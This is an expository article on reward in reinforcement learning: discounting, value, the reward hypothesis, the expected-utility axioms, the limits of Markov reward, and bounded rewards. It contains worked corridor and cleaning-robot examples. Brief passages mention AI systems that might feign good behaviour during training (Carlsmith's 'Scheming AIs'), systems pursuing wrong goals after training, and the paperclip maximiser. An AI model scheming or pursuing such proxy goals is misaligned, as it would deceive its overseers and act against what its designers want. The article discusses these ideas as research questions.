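# Reward as a statement of what an agent should value: bounds, the meaning of zero, and how reward signals become objectives

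## Reward, return, value and utility

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from numerical feedback. Researchers call the system the agent and everything outside it the environment. The feedback is called reward, a number attached to one step of the agent's behaviour. A designer who wants a robot to clean or a program to win at chess writes a reward function, which is a rule for assigning these numbers, and a learning method then searches for behaviour that collects a high total. A small vocabulary is shared by several separate questions about these numbers: what they can express, how large they may be, what a zero means, and whether a trained agent comes to pursue them.

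### The agent and its environment

The standard model runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets, and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. Its reward comes from a human supervisor, or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In the most general case, a policy maps each possible history to a probability for each action.

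Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, considered two alternatives to giving an agent its goal through a numerical reward. Building the goal into the agent limits it to that one goal. Explaining the goal in words requires an agent that already has a command of language, which even a dog lacks. A separate channel that carries only a measure of how good the current situation is avoids both problems. The agent's goal is then, in a narrow sense, always to get more reward, but the events that bring reward can be anything from winning a game to solving a puzzle.

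In this model, reward comes from outside the agent, even when the hardware that computes it is inside the robot's body. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. They include the computation of reward because it defines the task. The agent may know how reward is computed and still find the task hard, just as a person may know how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this model is a simplification, since a universe has no notion of reward for particular agents and reward is "an interpretation of the state of the environment". A more accurate model would have a third part, a goal system that interprets the state and computes the reward, but they include it in the environment for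 convenience.

### Return, discounting and value

An agent that receives many rewards needs a way to compare one sequence of them with another. The usual measure is the return, the sum of the rewards with later ones scaled down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ is the reward for the step after it, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and rewards more than 22 steps ahead contribute less than a tenth of that return.

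A cleaning robot starts in cell 2 of a five-cell corridor. Cell 1, at the left end, holds some crumbs, and cell 5, at the right end, holds a pile of dirt. The robot gets a reward of 0.5 for reaching the crumbs, 1 for reaching the pile and 0 for every other step, and its shift ends when it reaches either. Going left takes one step and gives a return of 0.5. Going right takes three steps, with rewards of 0, 0 and 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, so the robot does better to go right. With γ = 0.5, going right would give a return of only 0.25, and going left would be better. The two returns are equal when γ is about 0.71.

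The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from it under a given policy. The table gives the values of the three middle cells under three policies, with γ = 0.9.

| Policy | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go right | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Always go left | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Go left or right at random | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

Each cell's value depends on the values of its neighbours. Under the random policy, cell 3 gives no reward and leads to cell 2 or cell 4 with equal chance, so its value is 0.9 times the average of 0.51 and 0.76. In general, a value equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows. This relation is the Bellman equation, and many learning methods adjust their estimates until it holds. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher value from any situation. In the corridor, the optimal policy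 is to go right.

A state's value can be lower or higher than the immediate reward for leaving it. In Sutton and Barto's example grid, every move out of one special square gives a reward of 10, but the square's value is only 8.8 when the agent moves at random, because the move puts the agent near an edge, where each bump gives a reward of −1. Another square gives a reward of 5 and has a value of 5.3, because it leads somewhere better. The agent receives reward at each step, but a sensible agent chooses by value, which is a forecast of reward that it has to estimate from experience.

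The corridor is a Markov decision process because the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state description, which must include everything about the past that matters for the future. Suppose the shift no longer ends at the crumbs, so the robot can sweep up both the crumbs and the pile. The state must then record what the robot has already swept as well as the cell number, since the crumbs give a reward only once. The best first move is now toward the crumbs, because sweeping them before the pile gives a return of 0.5 + 0.9⁴ ≈ 1.16, against about 1.08 for the reverse order. Leike's more general setting drops the Markov assumption and lets everything depend on the whole history.

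### Utility

A utility function also assigns numbers, but it assigns them to whole outcomes, such as a state of the world or a complete history. The numbers represent preferences under uncertainty, in that the agent prefers whichever of two gambles has the higher expected utility. In *Utility versus Reward function*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) points out that an agent receives a reward after an observation, whereas it can only make worlds of high utility more or less probable. The corridor robot gets its reward of 1 when it reaches the pile. A utility function might instead assign 1 to every world in which the corridor is clean on Friday, even if someone has switched the robot off by then.

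For tasks with a fixed, finite number of steps, Armstrong proves that every reward function has a utility function with the same best policies, and vice versa. Given a reward function, the utility of a history is its total reward. Given a utility function, the reward at each step is the change in expected utility, calculated as if the agent would follow some default policy from then on. Both results assume that the agent calculates its probabilities perfectly.

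Without a last step, every bounded, discounted reward function still yields a bounded utility function, but some bounded utility functions yield no usable reward. Armstrong's example has two actions, waiting and pressing a button. Utility is 1 if the agent waits for ever and 0 if it ever presses the button. If the default policy eventually presses it, expected utility is 0 at every step, so every reward is 0 and the rewards give no reason to prefer waiting for ever, the only policy that achieves a utility of 1. Changing the default policy does not solve the problem, because pressing the button at the millionth step takes utility from 1 to 0, while nothing that happens so late can change a discounted sum of bounded rewards by much.

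Authors use these terms differently. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) calls the sum of future rewards the agent's "utility", and the expected sum its value. A utility maximiser is therefore the same thing as a reward maximiser in Hutter's usage, but not necessarily in Armstrong's.

### Three roles for one number

Sutton and Barto's opening chapter, *Introduction*, describes three roles for the reward signal in one paragraph. The signal "defines the goal" of the problem, its long-run total is the agent's "sole objective", and it is "the primary basis for altering the policy". These roles may coincide in a textbook exercise, but they are different, and much confusion about reward comes from conflating them.

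A reward is meant to express the designer's goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022), a study of when rewards can capture a goal, separates the designer, who holds the preferences, from the agent, which learns from a signal meant to reflect them. The designer may also observe more than the agent does. The reward the designer writes down is a proxy for what they want and may not match it. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), therefore distinguishes the task the designer has in mind, the proxy objective they specify, and what the system actually does.

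As a training signal, reward is an input to the procedure that changes the agent. In a comment, *How can reward be unnecessary as a ground-truth signal about alignment?*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner illustrates the difference with a dog learning to stand on its hind legs. The trainer rewards the dog when its front paws briefly leave the floor because this helps build the habit of standing up, although the trainer places no value on slightly raised paws. A reward can therefore teach well even if it is false as a statement of what the trainer values. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reward shapes a neural network like a chisel, and that treating it as a kind of utility function is usually a mistake.

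An agent can also pursue reward itself. A program that predicts its future rewards and picks the action with the highest forecast is built to do so. A trained neural network does not necessarily pursue reward, because the training procedure can use the reward to adjust the network without ever showing it the number. In *Scheming AIs*, an analysis of whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, Joe Carlsmith (2023) calls it a substantive hypothesis that training produces a system that seeks reward, one that the structure of the training process does not settle. A correct reward does not guarantee the right goal either. Google DeepMind (2022) describes systems that competently pursue a wrong goal after training on a correct specification.

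The corridor example shows how these roles differ. The designer wants a clean floor and gives a reward of 1 for reaching the pile. Training on that reward makes steps to the right more likely. The trained robot might be heading for dirt, for the right-hand end of the corridor, or for whatever triggers the reward. In this corridor, all three goals produce the same steps and the same return of 0.81. They lead to different steps only when something changes, for instance when the next pile is at the left end.

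Even careful writers can confuse reward as a training signal with reward as the agent's goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes training as a search over policies for one that maximises the rewards the AI expects in the future. The search does favour policies that score well, but this does not establish that the winning policy contains any expectation of reward. The confusion is easy to make because in a standard Markov decision process, as de Font Reaulx puts it in slides for a 2026 symposium, reward "teaches and is the target". His alternative separates these roles by treating reward signals as observations that provide evidence about a hidden quantity, which determines what the agent is after.

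### AIXI

Much of the theory concerns an idealised agent called AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it considers every computable environment, meaning every one whose behaviour, including rewards, a computer program could generate. Each environment gets a starting weight of roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that needs ten more bits of description than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations and rewards arrive. At each step it chooses the action with the highest expected return, averaged over the weighted environments and assuming that it will keep choosing in the same way. It explores exactly when it expects the information to increase its return. Other agents may do better in particular environments,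 but none has a higher expected return under this weighting (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*).

No computer can run AIXI, because the mixture is uncomputable. The definition also leaves open the discounting scheme and the programming language that fixes how long each description is, and Leike shows that an unlucky choice of language can make the agent misbehave drastically. AIXI is useful here because it pursues reward by definition, so the consequences of doing so can be proved. The design does not require reward, however. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the return with any continuous utility function over histories, meaning that two histories which agree for long enough have nearly the same utility, and they prove that an optimal policy still exists. Return is one such function, but the utility function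 in Armstrong's button example is not continuous, because a history with a very late press agrees for a long time with one that has no press, yet their utilities differ.

### The usual convention

Work in this tradition usually assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1, and that a step on which nothing noteworthy happens gives 0. Authors tend to state the bounds explicitly. Leike lists them among his assumptions, and Legg and Hutter include them in their definition of a reward. Authors mostly imply the assumption about zero through descriptions and examples. Hutter writes that the environment provides nonzero reward "from time to time", and Sutton and Barto give a chess program 0 for every position before the end of the game.

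Both halves need a justification, and they may not be compatible. Sutton and Barto's chess rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Adding 1 to each and halving the result brings them into the range from 0 to 1. Leike notes that this kind of rescaling leaves the best policies unchanged as long as the interaction never stops. A loss then scores 0, a win scores 1, and an uneventful move, which originally scored 0, scores 0.5. Scoring the uneventful move at 0 instead would give it the same reward as a loss. In the simplest case, where the only rewards are 0 and 1, Hutter himself interprets 0 as negative feedback, "called bad or error".

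## When a single number can stand for a goal

Deciding how large rewards may be and what a zero means assumes that numbers can express the goal. Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought ...". The signal is the reward, and a scalar is a single number rather than a list of numbers.

The reward hypothesis is too loose to prove or refute as stated because it does not define a goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over histories, where a gamble gives each possible history a probability. One policy is better than another if, from some step onward, it always produces the preferable gamble. A reward function expresses the goal if ranking policies by expected total reward gives the same order. Under these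 definitions, the hypothesis holds for Markov rewards exactly when the preferences satisfy five conditions. Four are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, and the fifth concerns time.

### The axioms of expected utility

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two gambles or be indifferent between them. Someone choosing between an apple and a banana meets this requirement by preferring either one or being equally happy with both, but not by having no view. The economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without this axiom in 1962, and the philosopher Ruth Chang has discussed values, such as justice and mercy, that may not be comparable. If some values are incomparable, representing the goal with a single number adds a comparison that the goal does not contain, because any number is greater than, less than or equal to any other.

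Transitivity requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate also prefers an apple to chocolate. Few people would reject this for their own goals, but a group can violate it. Suppose three flatmates vote on dinner. The first ranks curry above pizza and pizza above soup. The second ranks pizza first, then soup, then curry, and the third ranks soup first, then curry, then pizza. Two of the three prefer curry to pizza, two prefer pizza to soup, and two prefer soup to curry. A cooking robot that had to follow the majority would have no best dish to make, and no assignment of numbers to the dishes could represent the majority's preferences.

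Independence requires a preference between two options to stay the same when each is mixed with a third option in the same proportion. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. A designer who sets a limit on an average gives up this axiom. Suppose a delivery van has a fast route, which scores 1 for speed and −1 for safety, and a careful route, which scores 0 for speed and 1 for safety. Its owner wants the highest average speed score that keeps the average safety score at or above 0. The table is based on an example by Bowling and colleagues.

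| Option | Average speed | Average safety | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip between the routes | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Always fast | 1 | −1 | No |
| Coin flip, diluted with an equal chance of the careful route | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Always fast, diluted in the same way | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

The owner prefers the coin flip to always going fast. After dilution, the owner's preference reverses, which Independence forbids.

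Goals of this kind can also make the best plan change over time. Suppose a coin toss either forces the van onto the careful route or leaves the choice open. Before the toss, the best plan is to go fast if the choice stays open, but once it has stayed open, going fast breaks the limit. The best action therefore depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. Bowling and colleagues think this is much harder to accept than a failure of Independence as such.

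Continuity requires that if someone ranks an apple above a banana and a banana above chocolate, some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good to them as a banana for certain. People who think that no gain in speed justifies any chance of a fatal accident reject this axiom. In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that preferences satisfying the other three axioms still have a utility function, but utility may be an ordered list of numbers instead of a single number. Options are compared on the first number, and later numbers only break ties.

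Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, worked out a simple case for reinforcement learning. They assume one outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe one. Two numbers can then stand for the goal, one measuring the probability of staying safe and the other how good the safe outcomes are. Much of the usual theory still holds. Under a discounting assumption, some policy that needs neither memory nor randomness is best from every starting state. Constrained problems like the van's have no such guarantee, because they violate Independence as well as Continuity.

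Strict priority ranks the tiniest reduction in risk above any amount of everything else. Most people don't treat their own safety that way, since they accept the risk of driving to a shop. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives which allow no trade-off may be uncommon in practice. They add that a scalar reward may be enough for a task in a known, fixed environment. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic, memoryless policies, so a large enough penalty for the bad outcome ranks them all correctly.

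Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some utility function ranks every gamble by its expected utility. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Bowling and colleagues use a version of the theorem that covers gambles with finitely many outcomes, so it does not require utility to be bounded. The theorem leaves the zero and the unit of utility open, because adding a constant to utility or multiplying it by a positive number changes no preference. For this reason, Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare reward to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions with different numbers can express the same preferences.

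Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people often depart from this model of rational choice. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people pursue a goal is distinct from the goal itself. Under this distinction, human error isn't evidence against the hypothesis, but a person's rejection of an axiom after careful thought still could be.

### The condition on time

The four axioms already provide a kind of reward, since each step's reward can be the increase in utility it brings, much as in Armstrong's construction. But this increase generally depends on the entire history. A Markov reward, which depends only on the current step, requires a further condition that Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference.

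Let t be one step of experience, let A and B be two possible futures, and let u be utility. The condition is that putting t in front of both futures multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), whatever the futures are:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The original statement of the condition uses only preferences. Suppose γ(t) = 1 and a coin decides whether someone goes to a concert or to the dentist. One of the two visits will involve an hour's queue. The condition requires the person not to care which visit has the queue, because the chance of queueing is one half either way.

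The familiar formula for return follows in two lines. Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t on its own. The equation becomes

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

This is a reward for the current step plus a discounted utility for whatever follows. Applying it again to A, and so on, gives a discounted sum of Markov rewards. Conversely, any such sum satisfies the five conditions. The discount factor may vary from step to step, and can be 0 at the end of an episode or 1 throughout a task without discounting. Silviu Pitis had already argued in 2019 that a fixed discount factor cannot capture every preference one might consider rational.

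Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had used a similar condition, that past events never change which of two futures is preferable. Ordinary preferences often break it. Someone may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but also prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days. Putting 100 uneventful days before both options reverses the preference, which multiplying by a positive factor cannot do. Appetite can also break the condition, since a person who would choose coffee over water may choose water after three coffees. Such preferences can still satisfy the other four axioms. They then have a utility function, but no Markov reward expresses them unless the state records the relevant part of the past.

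### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Another approach starts with behaviour in a known environment. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who must convey a task to an agent through a reward function. The designer can describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is, when the state records only the agent's position.

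A smaller case is easy to prove in full. A cleaning robot alternates between two rooms, regardless of what it does there. In each room it can mop or vacuum, and its owner accepts any policy that uses the same method in both rooms. The robot's actions do not affect where it goes, so every policy gives the same discounted number of visits to room 1, d₁, and to room 2, d₂. With γ = 0.9 and a start in room 1, these are about 5.26 and 4.74. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for actions in the two rooms. A policy that takes action a in room 1 and action b in room 2 has the value

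V(a, b) = d₁r₁(a) + d₂r₂(b)

Adding the values of the two matching policies gives the same four terms as adding the values of the two mixed ones:

V(mop, mop) + V(vacuum, vacuum) = V(mop, vacuum) + V(vacuum, mop)

Suppose a reward function makes both matching policies optimal, with value V*. The left side is then 2V*, so the values of the two mixed policies also add up to 2V*. Neither value can exceed V*, so both must equal it, and all four policies are optimal. Dropping the requirement that the matching policies be equally good does not help, because if both were better than the mixed ones, the left side would be larger than the right, but the two sides are equal.

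The equation also rules out some orderings. An owner might rank mopping both rooms first, vacuuming both rooms second, and the mixed policies last, but that ranking would again make the left side larger. If we count only the first two steps of a trajectory, then d₁ = 1 and d₂ = γ, and the returns of the four possible sequences satisfy the same equation. So no Markov reward ranks both matching sequences above both mixed ones.

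Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the condition on time. The owner wants the robot to mop room 2 if it mopped room 1, but to vacuum room 2 if it vacuumed room 1, so the past reverses the owner's preference between the same two futures. In another of the 2021 counterexamples, Alice insists on a particular action in a state that Bob never reaches. Policies that differ only in that state produce identical histories, so Bowling and colleagues exclude such a preference by assumption. This seems reasonable if a goal is about what happens.

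It is often easy to check whether a Markov reward exists for a given task. Abel and colleagues turn the task into a set of linear inequalities, which an algorithm uses to find a suitable reward function or determine that none exists. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and the task description, although the description can be enormous if it is a complete ordering of policies. They also tested random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. This shows that the failures are not confined to contrived cases, although random sets are a poor guide to what designers want. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of several environments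 but no single reward that works in all of them.

Whether a reward can express a task depends on what "express" means. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that a Markov reward can make any policy optimal if the policy uses neither memory nor randomness, for example by giving 1 for the action the policy would take and 0 for every other action. But this requires the designer to know the right behaviour already, which leaves little for the agent to work out. Skalse and Abate therefore require the reward to rank all policies correctly. In a complex environment a learner rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also favour the better of two imperfect ones.

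### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Under this stricter standard, a single Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Skalse and Abate prove that if any such reward reproduces a ranking based on several reward functions, some weighted sum of those functions does too. Suppose an automated taxi has three policies whose scores for punctuality and energy saving are 10 and 0, 4 and 4, and 0 and 10. A designer who judges each policy by its weaker score prefers the balanced one, but no weighted sum ranks it first. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced policy always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. Flipping a coin between the two extreme policies would average 5 on both objectives, but a designer who wants balance on each trip will not accept that. A single Markov reward also cannot express strict priorities or minimum thresholds,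 except in trivial cases.

Attitudes to risk cause a different problem. Someone may prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this with a utility function that flattens as the total rises, such as the square root. The guaranteed reward then has a utility of about 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can apply such a curve to an existing return. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable infinite trajectories in the same way, one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. A preference based on the square root of the total satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but fails the condition on time. A further reward adds less utility when the total so far is large, but a Markov reward does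 not depend on that total.

Some instructions concern what an agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks, and one of their examples is that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. In a building with a known floor plan, a designer can list the rooms from which there is no way back and attach a penalty to each. That list will be wrong in a building where the one-way doors are elsewhere. Every modal task has a suitable Markov reward in any given environment, but no single reward works in every environment unless the task doesn't actually depend on what is possible. This limits what a designer can write down in advance more than what a single number can express. A scalar reward would be enough if it were computed using information about which doors open both ways.

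### Putting the past into the state

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that many of these failures come from a poor description of the state. In the cleaning example, the state can record which method the robot used in room 1. Room 2 then becomes two states, and a reward of 1 for the matching action in each is enough. A reward machine does this systematically. It is a small automaton that tracks relevant events, such as whether the robot has picked up a key, and sets the reward accordingly. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) studies agents whose state includes a running record of past reward, which allows for goals such as keeping the total within a certain range.

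The number of states an agent needs depends on how much of the past matters. Remembering one yes-or-no fact at most doubles the number, and remembering 20 can multiply it by about a million. If each step can turn out in ten ways, there are 10²⁰ histories of 20 steps, and an agent that treats each as a separate state will almost never see the same one twice. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on arbitrary histories are a reasonable target for learning. To keep the state small, a designer must know in advance what the agent needs to remember and make sure the agent can observe it.

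Memory repairs failures of the condition on time but not of the other axioms. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. An agent that subtracts more than twice the variance from the average prefers the steady total, but it must remember the first reward to get it. Once the state records that reward, a Markov reward can make the steady policy optimal. It still cannot reproduce every preference based on average and variance. These preferences violate Independence because a mixture of two options with no variance can itself have a high variance.

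*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies this distinction to animals. Having several drives does not refute the reward hypothesis, because the state can include the animal's hunger and thirst, which can determine the value of food and water. The paper argues that survival limits are different, because a drive that acts as a constraint on averages violates Independence and Continuity, as the van's safety limit does. The argument depends on the limit applying to an average. An animal dies of thirst on a particular day, and a utility function can give a low value to every history that includes such a day without violating Independence.

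### Reward is enough, or scalar reward is not

The best-known dispute about scalar reward concerns a bolder claim than Sutton's. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that every ability that makes up intelligence can be seen as serving the single end of collecting as much reward as possible. This is a claim about where abilities come from, whereas the reward hypothesis is about how to represent goals. A squirrel that maximises satiation needs to perceive, remember and plan. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects might learn about tides, invent tools and found a company. Silver and his co-authors accept that people also study problems with several objectives, but they regard these as special cases and note that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives.

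Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted combinations are too restrictive, since they cannot express strict priorities and can miss some of the best compromises. They also argued that methods for lists of rewards are more general than scalar methods, rather than less, because a scalar is a list of length one. Shuwa Miura proved in 2022 that lists of Markov rewards can express strictly more tasks than a single Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues accept the result but note that the extra tasks violate at least one of their axioms. Whether Miura's result counts against scalar reward or against those tasks depends on whether one accepts the axioms.

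Keeping objectives separate has practical advantages even for someone who accepts every axiom. Any agent that acts must settle the trade-off between objectives somehow, and if its choices satisfy the axioms, some utility function describes them. But the designer may not know the right trade-off during training, or may change it later. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when the weights change. An agent that has received only the weighted total cannot work out how much of it came from each objective. This is a strong argument for giving a learner separate rewards, but it does not show that the final goal needs more than one number.

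The argument from biology is weaker. Vamplew and colleagues note that animals have separate drives for food, water and company, and that the brain's valuation of each changes with the animal's condition. Including that condition in the state accounts for such changes. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* cites more recent findings indicating that individual dopamine neurons signal different kinds of prediction error instead of one common error. These signals are evidence about how brains learn, but a brain could use many training signals and still make choices that one utility function describes.

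The reply's other main argument concerns safety. Vamplew and colleagues liken the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They propose that developers keep safety and other concerns as separate objectives, so that people can inspect the trade-offs, change them after a mishap, and have the agent defer to a human when it is unsure which trade-off people want. This would make some mistakes easier to find and correct, but a designer could still write down an expressible goal wrongly, because each number in a list can misstate its objective just as a single reward can. Vamplew and colleagues also say that their approach would not necessarily keep a superhuman system manageable.

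*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that the field should relax. Abel and Ho catalogue alternatives that can express more than Markov reward, including risk-sensitive, constrained and lexicographic goals. They also explain that Markov reward remains attractive because it lets an algorithm compute values efficiently, one step at a time. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) instead keep the scalar and try to make it easier to get right. They break a task described in ordinary language into basic objectives, choose measurable quantities to represent them, and have a person compare outcomes until the answers determine the weights. The resulting reward is a weighted sum, so the method suits people who would trade these quantities against each other at a constant rate.

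## Why the reward is assumed to be bounded

Some goals that a single number can express, such as saving as many lives as possible, have no obvious maximum. Theorists still almost always assume that rewards stay within fixed limits, and Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the only necessary condition on the set of rewards. Some reasons for the assumption are just convenience, but others come close to proving that an agent could not compare its options at all if its rewards had no limit.

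### Finite returns

If no reward is larger in size than R, a geometric series limits the return:

|G| ≤ R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ)

With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, every return lies between −10 and 10, so an agent can compare any two policies by their returns, even if they run forever. If two policies both had infinite returns, the agent could not use those returns to choose between them, even if one policy received twice as much reward at every step.

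A bound on the reward is sufficient for finite returns but not necessary, because discounting can offset some growth in the reward. The table shows four reward sequences with γ = 0.9.

| Reward at step t | First three discounted rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 10 |
| t | 1, 1.8, 2.43 | 100 |
| 1.1^t | 1.1, 1.09, 1.08 | 110 |
| 2^t | 2, 3.6, 6.48 | Infinite |

Steady exponential growth is harmless here as long as the reward grows by a factor of less than 1/γ per step, or about 11%. With other ways of discounting, the return stays finite only for slower growth. Leike allows any discount function whose weights have a finite sum, such as one that weights step t by 1/t². If the reward at step t is t, the return is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. If rewards are never negative, only bounded sequences have a finite return under every such discount function. An unbounded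 sequence has steps at which the reward exceeds 2, 4, 8 and so on. Giving those steps the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on makes each add at least 1 to the return, which is therefore infinite. A bound is thus the natural assumption for a theorist who wants results that hold for every such discount function.

Unbounded rewards can also leave an agent without a best policy, even if every policy has a finite return. Suppose an agent can collect a prize once, and the prize is worth 2^t at step t. With γ = 0.9, each step of delay raises the prize's discounted value by 80%. Collecting the prize one step later is therefore always better, but an agent that waits for ever gets nothing. If the prize had a maximum value, further delay would eventually reduce the return. Leike assumes bounded rewards partly for this reason. Bounded rewards, finite sets of actions and observations, and a summable discount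 function together guarantee that every environment has an optimal policy.

Without discounting, returns can be infinite even when rewards are bounded, as Majeed points out, since a reward of 1 at every step has an infinite sum. Some tasks avoid this problem because they always end. Another option is to judge a policy by its long-run average reward, which can't exceed the largest single reward. However, this average ignores any finite stretch of time, so an agent that wastes its first million steps can score as well as one that starts work immediately.

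### A limit on each step and a limit on the total

Legg and Hutter impose a stronger condition. They keep each reward between 0 and 1 and also require that the rewards in an environment add up to no more than 1. They wanted a single measure of intelligence, and discounting would have left them with a free parameter that affects which agent scores higher. They illustrate this with an environment that gives a reward of 1 for one action and 0 for the other. One agent chooses at random. A second agent gets nothing for 100 steps, chooses perfectly until step 5,000, and then chooses at random. The random agent does better over the first 100 steps, the second does better over the first 5,000, and their long-run averages are equal.

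They observe that discounting keeps the total reward finite and sets how much early rewards count compared with late ones. A limit on the total keeps it finite directly and lets the environment set how much early and late rewards count. For example, an environment might give rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which has the same effect as giving 1/2 at every step to an agent with a discount factor of 0.5. An environment that gives 1 at every step stays within the limit on each step but exceeds the limit on the total at step 2.

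Requiring a whole universe to respect a limit on reward may seem unreasonable. Legg and Hutter answer that the limit belongs to the goal system, which their simplified model treats as part of the environment. That answer works for a designer, who can choose how to score events, but it doesn't show that what the designer cares about has a limit.

### Learning and planning

Boundedness also helps an agent to calculate values. A standard method, value iteration, starts with a guess V(s) for the value of every state s and improves all the guesses with the Bellman equation:

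new V(s) = the largest, over actions a, of [r(s, a) + γ × the average of V over the next states]

In the five-cell corridor with crumbs at one end and dirt at the other, suppose the guesses for the three middle cells all start at 0. The first update changes them to 0.5, 0 and 1, and the second changes them to 0.5, 0.9 and 1. The third gives the correct values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which further updates do not change.

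Value iteration works because each update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of guesses closer together. Suppose two sets of guesses, V and W, differ by at most d in any state. For a given state and action, the update adds the same reward to both, so the rewards cancel when we compare the results. The remaining difference is γ times an average of differences that are each at most d, so it is at most γd. Taking the largest result over all actions can't increase this bound. After k updates, the two sets of guesses differ by at most γᵏd.

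So only one bounded set of values satisfies the Bellman equation, and updates approach it from any bounded starting point. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the true values lie between 0 and 10, so initial guesses of 0 are wrong by at most 10. After 44 updates, the error is below 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the values can reach 100, and the same accuracy may take 688 updates. Imperfect estimates can still be useful, because an agent that picks the best-looking action according to values with an error of at most ε loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) in return, which is 1.8 for an error of 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

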